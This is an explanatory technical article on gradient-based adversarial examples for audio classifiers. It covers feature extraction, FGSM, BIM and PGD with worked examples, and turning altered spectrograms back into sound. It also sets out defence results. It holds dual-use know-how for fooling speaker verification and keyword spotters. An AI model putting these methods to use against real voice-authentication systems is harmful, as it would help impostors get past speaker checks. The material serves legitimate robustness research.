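# Gradient-based adversarial examples in the feature space of audio classifiers, and their dependence on white-box access

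## How audio classifiers turn sound into features

An audio classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a recording, such as the word spoken, the speaker's mood or the genre of a song. For most of these networks, a fixed signal-processing step first converts the sound wave into a table of numbers, called acoustic features, which the network takes as its input. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. In a feature-space attack, the attacker alters the table instead of the sound. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses calculus to work out how the model's error changes with each number in the table, then adjusts the numbers in the direction that increases the error. Calculating this exactly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal weights.

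Published attacks target a handful of tasks, most of which *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) defines for its benchmark of speech models. Keyword spotting sorts short utterances into a fixed set of words; the benchmark's version has ten words, plus one class for silence and one for everything else. Emotion recognition labels an utterance as neutral, happy, sad or angry. Speaker verification determines whether the same person spoke in two recordings. Speech recognition, or transcription, turns an utterance into text. Music genre classification, which is not part of the benchmark, labels a track as rock, jazz and so on.

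Transcription differs from other audio classification tasks because its output is a string of any length rather than one label from a short list. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical recogniser in which the network assigns probabilities to characters in each slice of about 20 milliseconds, and a decoder then assembles the words. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control the probabilities across all of those slices together.

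### One second of speech, step by step

To record one second of speech at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the converter behind the microphone measures the signal 16,000 times and typically stores each measurement as an integer between −32,768 and 32,767. This rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

Speech changes too quickly for a single frequency analysis of the whole second to be much use. The pipeline therefore cuts the signal into overlapping frames, each short enough for the sound to hold roughly steady inside it. Jakuš and Džapo (2025), in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU*, use frames of 25 ms (400 samples) and start a new one every 10 ms (160 samples). One second then yields

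1 + ⌊(16,000 − 400) / 160⌋ = 98 frames,

with 80 samples left over at the end. Because the frames overlap, the data has grown at this point, to 98 × 400 = 39,200 numbers. The pipeline multiplies each frame by a Hamming window, w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46·cos(2πn/400), which fades the frame out at both ends. Without the fade, the abrupt edges would show up in the next step as frequencies that the sound does not contain.

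That next step is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a frame as a sum of waves of different frequencies:

X(k) = Σₙ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Each X(k) is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave at frequency k, and its angle is the wave's phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. ETSI's *Speech Processing, Transmission and Quality Aspects (STQ); Distributed speech recognition* (2003), a European telecommunications standard, pads each 400-sample frame with zeros to N = 512. The frequencies are then 31.25 Hz apart and, because of symmetry, only 257 values per frame are distinct.

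The pipeline now keeps the magnitudes |X(k)| and discards the phase. This loses information. For example, flipping the sign of every sample changes the waveform but none of the magnitudes. Recovering sound from the magnitudes therefore requires estimating the phase. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, treat spectrogram and waveform as freely convertible in both directions, which holds for the complex values but not for the magnitudes.

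Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives the conversion from hertz as

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

The first 1,000 Hz take up about 1,000 mels, while the stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only about 140. A bank of triangular filters, equally spaced in mels, adds up the energy in each band:

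E(m) = Σₖ Hₘ(k) · |X(k)|²

where Hₘ(k) is the weight that filter m gives to frequency k. (The ETSI standard sums magnitudes where this formula sums squares; designs differ.) Jakuš and Džapo use 40 filters between 40 Hz and 7.6 kHz. With equal mel spacing, the lowest filter is about 90 Hz wide and covers three of the Fourier values, and the highest is about 920 Hz wide and covers some thirty. Those thirty values become a single number, and nothing later in the pipeline can tell how the energy lay among them.

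Taking the logarithm, L(m) = ln E(m), imitates the ear again, since people hear differences in level roughly as ratios. It also makes the features less sensitive to a speaker moving closer to the microphone. The result, 98 frames by 40 bands, is the log-mel spectrogram. This step loses no information except where a floor is applied to keep the values for near-silence from approaching minus infinity.

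Many systems stop there. Others go on to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, by applying a cosine transform across the bands of each frame:

C(i) = Σⱼ L(j) · cos(πi(j − ½)/40), for i = 0, 1, 2, …

C(0) is the sum of the log energies, so it tracks overall level. The next few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends mostly on the position of the tongue and lips. The high ones describe fast ripples from band to band, which reflect the pitch of the voice. The transform would be reversible with all 40 coefficients, but the ETSI standard keeps only the first 13 and Jakuš and Džapo's keyword spotter keeps only the first 20, which discards information.

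| Stage | Size for one second | Count | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 samples | 16,000 | |
| Frames | 98 × 400 | 39,200 | 80 samples at the end |
| Fourier transform | 98 × 257, complex | 25,186 | nothing |
| Magnitude | 98 × 257 | 25,186 | phase |
| Mel bands | 98 × 40 | 3,920 | fine detail in frequency |
| Logarithm | 98 × 40 | 3,920 | almost nothing |
| MFCCs | 98 × 13 | 1,274 | ripples across the bands |

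The designer chooses the frame length, the step and the number of bands, often by trial and error, as *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) points out. The cosine transform is optional. *A Fast Network Exploration Strategy to Profile Low Energy Consumption* (2022) describes a keyword spotter that turns one second of audio (22,050 samples) into a 44 × 13 table. A perturbation made for a 98 × 20 table does not fit that model, so an attacker has to know the preprocessing as well as the network.

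MFCCs suited older speech models, which worked poorly with correlated inputs, because the cosine transform removes much of the correlation between neighbouring bands. Neural networks do not need decorrelated inputs, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *SoK* that plain filter-bank features were becoming dominant in speech recognition.

### Fixed features and learned ones

Engineers wrote every formula above by hand, and training changes none of them. Abdullah and colleagues stress that this differs from image recognition, where the network nearly always works on the raw pixels. Some audio networks start from the waveform and learn their own first stage. As of *Efficient Keyword Spotting by capturing long-range interactions with Temporal Lambda Networks* (2021), this had not made keyword spotting more accurate than using mel spectrograms.

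The same literature also uses "feature" for values computed by a network's trained layers. In *Teaching keyword spotters to spot new keywords with limited examples* (2021), two seconds of speech become 40-band log-mel features (about 198 frames, so nearly 8,000 numbers), and six blocks of trained layers then turn these into a "feature vector" of 96 numbers. Anyone can compute the log-mel features of any recording from a formula, but the feature vector depends on the trained weights and would come out differently after another training run. Such learned vectors are also called embeddings, and the part of a speech model that produces them is the encoder. "Feature space", without the word "learned" in front, means the set of all values that the acoustic features can take. For a 98 × 40 spectrogram, this space has 3,920 dimensions.

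Yang and colleagues compared both kinds of features. Their filter-bank baseline has no parameters. The encoder wav2vec 2.0 Base has 95 million, takes the waveform as input and emits one vector every 20 ms. With a single linear layer on top, the filter-bank features reached 8.6% accuracy at keyword spotting and the wav2vec 2.0 embeddings reached 96.2%. Acoustic features do contain the necessary information, but a linear layer is too weak to extract it. Jakuš and Džapo's small network, with under 28,000 parameters, found 164 of the 195 instances of its one keyword from MFCCs alone, with 64 false alarms among 10,810 other clips. In a system with a large encoder, though, nearly all of the useful computation happens inside the encoder.

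### Attacks and access

The original features are x, and the perturbation that the attacker adds to them is δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output for x + δ. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong output that the attacker chose in advance, such as "yes" for a recording of "no", or a particular sentence if the model transcribes speech.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from a given label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each input number. For a 98 × 40 spectrogram, the gradient is another 98 × 40 table, and each cell holds the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding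 spectrogram value increases slightly.

Researchers classify attacks as white-, grey- or black-box by how much the attacker knows. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. However, an attacker can compute a gradient with just the architecture, weights and preprocessing, and white-box access usually means knowing those. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but does not know the weights. Grey-box access is between the two. Chen and colleagues define it as full knowledge of one or more modules of a speech system, but not all of them. The encoder is the obvious candidate for the known module.

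What an attacker knows about a classifier is separate from where they can insert altered input. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't separate the two: their white-box attacker feeds altered spectrograms straight into the classifier, while their black-box attacker can submit only sound. But someone who knows every weight of a phone's keyword spotter may still be able to reach it only through the microphone, because most systems compute features internally and don't accept precomputed ones. The ETSI standard is an exception, since the handset computes MFCCs and sends them over a data channel to a remote recogniser. However, the features are heavily compressed on the way, which could well erase a subtle change.

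### Measuring the size of a change

An attack is only interesting if the change is small, and in audio "small" has several meanings that can come apart badly. The commonest limit in feature space is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single number:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

A limit of 0.1 lets every cell of the spectrogram move by up to 0.1 in either direction. For waveforms the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the total energy of the original with that of the perturbation:

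SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ x² / Σ δ²) decibels

where x and δ now stand for the samples of the original sound and of the change. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the original's amplitude, and at 40 dB a hundredth. Higher is quieter.

A perturbation with a small maximum norm in feature space can still make a loud change to the sound, mainly because of the logarithm. Adding 0.1 to a log-mel value multiplies the energy in that band by e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. The added energy is therefore negligible in a nearly silent band, but a million times larger in a band a million times stronger. Rescaling makes the norm even harder to interpret, since speech systems often rescale their features to between −1 and 1 before the network. If the log energies originally spanned 20 units, about 87 dB, then 0.1 on the new scale is a full unit on the old one and nearly triples the energy in the band. Esmaeilpour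 and colleagues, who treat spectrograms as images, state one of their limits on a scale from 0 to 255, which can't be converted to decibels without knowing how they drew the image. With MFCCs, a change to one coefficient spreads over all 40 bands of the frame.

SNR can also misrepresent how audible a change is. The upside-down waveform from earlier sounds the same as the original and has identical features, but the difference between the two has twice the amplitude of the original. The SNR is therefore −6 dB, which nominally means the perturbation is louder than the speech. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that SNR reflects how much the signal changed, not what people perceive. Perceived loudness also depends on frequency and isn't proportional to energy.

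The remaining option is to ask listeners, and the standard procedure is the ABX test. A listener hears two sounds, A and B, then a third, X, which is a copy of one of them, and has to decide which. A listener who cannot tell A from B will be right half of the time. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports such a test with 50 pairs of original and adversarial recordings and eight listeners for each pair. On average they were right 54% of the time. If the 400 answers were independent, guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in ten, so the result is compatible with listeners hearing no difference. However, both sounds in each pair had been through the same lossy conversion from mel spectrogram back to audio, so the test isolates the effect of the perturbation and does not show how either version compares with the untouched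 recording.

*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes a similar test, which was limited to 25 pairs to keep listeners from tiring and formally compared 19 complete sets of answers with the 50% expected from guessing. Such a comparison can show that people hear a difference, but it can't prove that they hear none, and a small test will miss a faint difference. The paper also notes that ABX is stricter than its attack requires, because a fake voice only has to sound like the victim and keep the words, even if a careful listener could tell it from another version played a moment before.

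## Computing a perturbation from the gradient

Training a classifier and attacking one use the same calculus. In training, the engineer holds the recordings fixed and changes the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the features so that the loss rises. With features x, correct label y and weights θ, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

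where ε is the most that any single value may move. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, pose this problem for speaker verification, with x as the mel or MFCC table of the recording under test. They leave the claimed speaker's enrolment recordings alone, to keep the attack realistic. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, pose it for log-mel spectrograms of birdsong.

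The loss of a deep network is too irregular to maximise exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with its first-order approximation, which is accurate close to x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ is the slope for the i-th value. The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Under the maximum norm, every value has its own allowance, from −ε to ε, and using it up in one cell of the spectrogram takes nothing away from another. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Together these give

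δ = ε · sign(g)

which is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is ε·Σ|gᵢ|. The computation takes a single backward pass through the network, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out, but it comes with no guarantee that the model will err.

FGSM moves a cell with a slope of 0.001 as far as one with a slope of 10 because it limits the maximum norm of the change. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change, √(Σδᵢ²), the best step would be δ = ε·g/√(Σgᵢ²), which moves the steep cells most. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, the first-order rise in the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, and for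 Euclidean length it is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

### A worked example with four values

Take a classifier that reads only four log-mel values and computes the score s = w·x, where a positive score means class A and a negative one class B. For the values and weights in the table below,

s = 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.36

so the classifier picks A. The logistic function converts the score into a probability for A, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) ≈ 0.589, and the loss is −ln p ≈ 0.529. The slope of the loss for each value is −(1 − p)·wᵢ, or about −0.411·wᵢ.

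| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight w | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.329 | 0.205 | −0.123 | 0.164 |
| FGSM step, ε = 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Altered x | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The score for the altered values is 0.64 − 0.40 + 0 − 0.28 = −0.04, which corresponds to class B. The score has fallen by 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.4, although no value has changed by more than 0.2. If the features are unscaled natural logarithms of energy, a change of 0.2 is about 0.9 dB in a band.

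Because this score is linear in x, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the limit allows, as Goodfellow and colleagues note for logistic regression in general. Of the 16 ways to move the four values up or down by 0.2, only the FGSM change flips the class. The next most damaging change differs only in the sign on value 3, which has the smallest weight. It lowers the score by 0.28, to 0.08, so the answer is still A.

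### Where the weights enter

In the example, the slopes are the weights multiplied by a common factor. A deep network needs the chain rule. Suppose the features pass through K layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix Wₖ and adds a bias, and every layer but the last then sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). If the last layer's outputs become class probabilities in the usual way, the gradient is

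∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ D_(K−1) W_Kᵀ (p − e_y)

where p is now the list of class probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose output was positive and a 0 for every unit that ReLU set to zero. Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left. It starts with the error at the output, multiplies by the last layer's weights, drops the units that were off, and carries on until it reaches the features.

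Every weight matrix appears in the product, and the biases matter too because they help determine which units are on. An attacker who lacks one layer cannot finish the calculation, but they can still compute gradients within the layers they have if they choose an objective that depends only on those layers. Heinrich and colleagues use such an objective when they look for a small change to the spectrogram that makes the network's embedding as different as possible from the original, which requires the encoder's weights but not the classifier's.

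*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) lists the training data among the things an FGSM attacker must have. However, the FGSM formula depends on the training data only through the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by submitting altered inputs and observing the output, though this requires extra queries.

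### Repeating the step

FGSM measures the slopes once, at x, and then moves the full distance. The step can fail if the slopes change along the way, even in the four-value example. Suppose the model also has a hidden unit that adds 2·max(0, x₂ − 0.77) to the score. At the original x₂ = 0.6 the unit is off, so it changes neither the score nor the four slopes, and FGSM takes the same step. But at x₂ = 0.8 the unit is on and adds 0.06, so the score ends at 0.02 and the class does not change.

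The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, measures the slopes again after every small step:

1. Start at the original features, x⁽⁰⁾ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the result, so that any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

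As a formula,

x⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ⁿ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁿ⁾, y)))

With α = 0.05, the first four steps in the example reach the same point as FGSM. By then the hidden unit is on, and the slope for x₂ has reversed. The fifth step therefore moves x₂ back to 0.75 and switches the unit off, while clipping holds the other three values at their limits. The score is now −0.015, which corresponds to class B. A sixth step would push x₂ up again and undo this, so it helps to keep the best point found so far.

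Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the limit instead of from x, and after each step they project the result onto the nearest allowed point. Under the maximum norm, projecting is the same as clipping. The software library that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents accordingly implements BIM as PGD without the random start. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss. On the loss itself, an untargeted attack climbs.)

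The random start guards against getting stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this risk by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better. This is plausible for the small image networks they studied, but hard to prove for any network. PGD is still a standard test for audio models. *REVERB-FL* (2025) uses it on spectrograms, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses it on waveforms.

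The benefit of taking repeated gradient steps depends on the model and on ε. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an image classifier on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, but accuracy fell little further until ε reached 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and BIM was stronger at every ε below 48. The difference matters most when testing whether a model is robust. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. Koerich and colleagues also found BIM stronger than FGSM on music spectrograms.

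### Aiming for a chosen label

To make the model give a particular wrong label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Only the label and one sign change:

x⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ⁿ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁿ⁾, t)))

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent, because making B more likely makes A less likely. With more classes, they can differ. An untargeted attack on a recording of "no" may stop at "go", the nearest mistake. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on photographs tended to turn one breed of sled dog into another. They instead targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each image, which made it misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly, even at fairly small ε. Transcription requires a loss that also accounts for the timing of the characters.

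The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes untargeted attacks as "undoing training" and targeted attacks as reducing the loss on a false training pair, (x, t). The analogy is good as long as it is clear that the model never changes.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m, the FGSM step shifts the score by εmn, because the inputs' small contributions all have the same sign.

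Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε·√(Σwᵢ²), or εm√n when the weights are equal in size. In the four-value example this is 0.21, about half of what FGSM achieves. For a 98 × 40 spectrogram with equal weights, the aligned change has √3,920 ≈ 63 times the effect of typical noise. A classifier can therefore cope well with hiss and still fail under a perturbation that is no larger in any cell. Training on noise helps only a little. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers misread 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with random ±ε noise. Training a similar but larger network on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

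The attacker does not need to get every sign right. With equal weights, a perturbation with 60% of its signs right and 40% wrong still has a fifth of the full effect. For the 98 × 40 spectrogram, that is about 12 times the effect of typical noise. An approximate gradient can therefore be very useful when the input is large.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the estimate εmn because designers shrink a unit's initial weights as its number of inputs grows, to keep its output the same size. With m proportional to 1/√n, the aligned shift grows as √n instead of n, and the effect of random noise does not grow at all. The researchers prove the √n growth for a broad class of feedforward networks before training. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged small images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The sum of the absolute slopes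 still grew as √n, although accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size. Strong enough regularisation to penalise steep slopes removed the growth but eventually reduced accuracy.

These experiments did not include audio, but spectrograms have a similar redundancy because starting frames more often adds columns that largely repeat their neighbours. Kreuk and colleagues start a frame every 4 ms to make the sound easier to rebuild, which gives 2.5 times as many columns as a 10 ms step. If the √n rule carries over, the extra columns alone would make an aligned change about 1.6 times as effective. The rule can't be used to compare a spectrogram with a waveform, because ε measures different things in the two.

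### Where the linear account fails

All of this assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the distance the attacker moves. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested that assumption for image classifiers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every linear piece that a given line passes through. If the linear account held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The line between them crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction (a median of 1.36 times as many in one comparison). Gradients along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

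Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their networks, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, which suggests that first-order effects dominate. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because FGSM doesn't need the gradient to stay constant as long as the step raises the loss enough, and every FGSM image that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined had changed class. The size of the perturbation also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran their test with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD reach similar examples when ε is small, but that as ε grows, successful perturbations are less and less related to the gradient at the starting point, and some even point against it. The linear argument is therefore a good reason to expect damage from a small step aligned with the gradient,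 but it is unreliable for larger perturbations.

A single FGSM step fails most clearly in speech recognition. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to make the recogniser DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence by taking one such step on the waveform. The loss at first fell faster in that direction than towards an adversarial example they had already found, but it soon levelled off, and DeepSpeech did not output the sentence. Many small steps did succeed, and a single untargeted step was enough to cause some error. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the MFCC computation and to the network's recurrent layers, which process the frames one after another. An attack on the features avoids the MFCC computation but not the recurrent layers. Yet one FGSM step on the features made Kreuk and colleagues' speaker-verification model, which is also recurrent, wrong more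 than half the time. The models differ in other ways, but the task probably explains much of the difference in results, since it is much easier to flip one yes-or-no decision in a single step than to control every character of a sentence.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no widely accepted explanation for why networks are so sensitive. Their candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more learned features than it has units, so the features overlap slightly. An attacker can then nudge many overlapping features at once, and the small interferences add up much as the small input changes do in the linear account. In toy models, more superposition made networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attack reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training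 reduces superposition, and only indirectly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points instead to the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which has far more dimensions than the set people would accept. FGSM and PGD work the same way whichever account is right.

### The output is a table

When applied to features, each of these methods produces x + δ, a table of altered feature values. Since most systems accept only sound, the attacker still needs a waveform whose features are close to that table. The table lacks phase, and there may be no waveform that matches it exactly, because overlapping frames share samples and their columns cannot vary independently. Clipping the spectrogram entries to keep them in range does not ensure that any sound has that spectrogram, although *REVERB-FL* clips them so that the result will "remain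 a valid audio signal".

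## Turning altered features back into sound

Some types of altered features are harder to turn back into a waveform than others. With a magnitude spectrogram, the difficulty comes from the missing phase and the overlapping frames. Mel bands discard further detail. MFCCs are the hardest, because they can reduce the 400 samples of a 25 ms frame to 13 numbers.

### Spectrograms that no sound produces

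A simple count shows that most altered magnitude spectrograms match no waveform. The 98 frames from the one-second example draw on 15,920 samples but contain 25,186 magnitudes. The waveforms can therefore reach only a thin subset of the possible tables, much as a curve cannot fill a plane. Researchers call the tables in that subset valid or consistent. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, derived the conditions that a table of complex values must meet to be the spectrogram of a real signal. The easiest check is to convert the table to sound and back. If F stands for framing and Fourier-transforming a signal, and F⁻¹ for the reverse, then a consistent table U satisfies

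F(F⁻¹(U)) = U

AudioLabs' *Signal Reconstruction*, an online notebook on music processing, has an example of a table that fails the check. The signal is 64 samples of a sine wave with a spike in the middle, cut into three half-overlapping frames of 32 samples. To remove the spike, the notebook sets every value in the middle frame to zero. But each half of the middle frame is also covered by a neighboring frame, so converting the table to sound fills the gap with whatever those two frames contain. The spectrogram of that sound therefore no longer has zeros in its middle column.

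This can greatly weaken gradient-based perturbations. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* describes enforcing consistency as a kind of smoothing along both time and frequency. FGSM moves every cell up or down by the full ε, so smoothing cancels much of the change where neighbouring cells move in opposite directions.

For example, an attack on a steady tone, analysed with 25 ms Hamming frames and a 10 ms step, might raise the tone's magnitude by 10% in one frame, lower it by 10% in the next, and so on. When the altered frames are converted to sound with the original phase and then back, the magnitude alternates by only about 2.3%. A 10% rise in every frame would be preserved, because it just makes the tone louder. To get the full 10% alternation, the attacker would have to make the tone itself pulse by about 40%, which adds energy at nearby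 frequencies and so changes other cells.

A log-mel spectrogram has only 3,920 values for the same second of audio, so if one waveform matches it, many others do too. But the frames still overlap, so the attacker still can't vary neighbouring columns freely.

### Estimating the phase or borrowing it

When a table contains phases as well as magnitudes, there is a formula for the best waveform. Griffin and Lim published it in 1984, and AudioLabs gives it as

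x(r) = Σₙ w(r − nH) · vₙ(r − nH) / Σₙ w(r − nH)²

where vₙ is the stretch of sound that frame n alone would give, w is the window and H is the step between frames. The formula fades each stretch with the window a second time, adds the stretches where they overlap, and divides by the total of the squared windows. No other waveform has a spectrogram closer to the table in squared error.

Without the phases no such formula exists, and the usual method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, from the same 1984 article:

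1. Give every cell of the table a random phase.
2. Convert the table to a waveform.
3. Compute the spectrogram of that waveform. Keep its phases, but put the target magnitudes back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

*GLA-Grad++* (2025), which combines the Griffin-Lim algorithm with a learned speech synthesiser, describes the algorithm as alternating between the set of spectrograms with the target magnitudes and the set of consistent spectrograms. A spectrogram in both sets would be an exact solution, but an altered spectrogram usually has none, so the algorithm stops at a local minimum of the mismatch. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (2023) derives the same procedure as a projected gradient method. It therefore has the same structure as a PGD attack, with the set of consistent spectrograms in place of the ε limit.

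Griffin-Lim produces audible artifacts. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) lists extra reverberation and "phasiness", and attributes them to poor starting phases. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a textbook page with a sound example, describes the distortion as relatively easy to hear but the overall quality as good. The new waveform's phases also differ from the original's, so its SNR against the original can be very low even when the two sound alike, as with the upside-down waveform.

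An attacker can often avoid estimating the phase, because they have the original recording. They can combine its phases with the altered magnitudes and apply the least-squares formula once, as Koerich and colleagues did for music. If the changes are small, the original phases nearly fit. In *On the Inversion of Mel-Frequency Cepstral Coefficients for Speech Enhancement Applications*, Boucheron and De Leon (2008) measured the benefit on speech from ten people, using PESQ, an automatic quality score with a maximum of about 4.5. Estimating the phase lowered the score by about 1.2 points, while reusing the original phase with the least-squares formula lowered it by almost nothing.

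### Working back from MFCCs

Juvela, Bollepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Speech waveform synthesis from MFCC sequences with generative adversarial networks*, write MFCC computation and its approximate inverse as

C = D · log(M · S)

Ŝ = M⁺ · exp(D⁺ · C)

where S is the magnitude spectrogram, M the mel filter bank and D the shortened cosine transform. M⁺ and D⁺ are pseudoinverses, which undo M and D as well as a matrix can. For the cosine transform, this means filling in zeros for the dropped coefficients and inverting. For the filter bank, it means choosing the spectrum with the smallest sum of squares among those that give the right band values. That spectrum can contain negative magnitudes, which Juvela and colleagues set to zero. The widely used Python library librosa takes a similar route. It inverts the cosine transform, undoes the logarithm, estimates a full spectrogram and finishes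 with Griffin-Lim.

None of these steps recovers the pitch. In voiced speech the vocal folds produce evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum, and MFCCs of the usual size smooth them away. Juvela and colleagues trained a network to predict the pitch from MFCCs made with 24 filters and 20 coefficients. With two to four hours of speech from a single professional speaker, the predicted pitch had a correlation of 0.99 with the real pitch. They then synthesised speech that they describe as high quality. But this is new speech in a voice the network has learned, which is less useful to an attacker who wants a barely altered copy of a given recording.

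Boucheron and De Leon's near-perfect result overstates how well MFCC inversion usually works, because they kept all 56 coefficients from 56 filters. They also applied the filters after the logarithm instead of before it, which makes the computation easier to invert. They then tested each coefficient's importance by replacing it with its average over the recording. Replacing the zeroth, which tracks overall level, lowered the result by about 1.2 points. The first ten or so mattered most after that. Replacing coefficients 20 to 30 and 50 to 56 caused smaller losses, which they attribute to the pitch of the female and male speakers respectively. A system that keeps only 13 coefficients discards both of those ranges.

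### What is left after the model recomputes the features

When the attacker plays or submits the new waveform, the classifier computes its own features from it, and these differ from the ones the attacker designed. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this mismatch as a defence by converting incoming speech to a mel spectrogram and back, which distorts the sound enough to change the speech recogniser's own mel features.

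In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested how much of an attack remains after speech is converted to a spectrogram and back. They attacked a speaker-verification model with BIM on the waveform at four strengths, rebuilt the attacked speech from its spectrogram, and ran the verification again. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equal. It can exceed 50% because a successful attack reverses the model's decisions.

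| Speech given to the model | No attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 2.88% | 74.04% | 99.33% |
| Rebuilt from the full spectrogram, Griffin-Lim | 3.93% | 39.49% | 95.23% |
| Rebuilt from the mel spectrogram, Griffin-Lim | 3.81% | 26.67% | 88.41% |
| Rebuilt from the log-mel spectrogram, neural vocoder | 3.39% | 30.37% | 87.58% |

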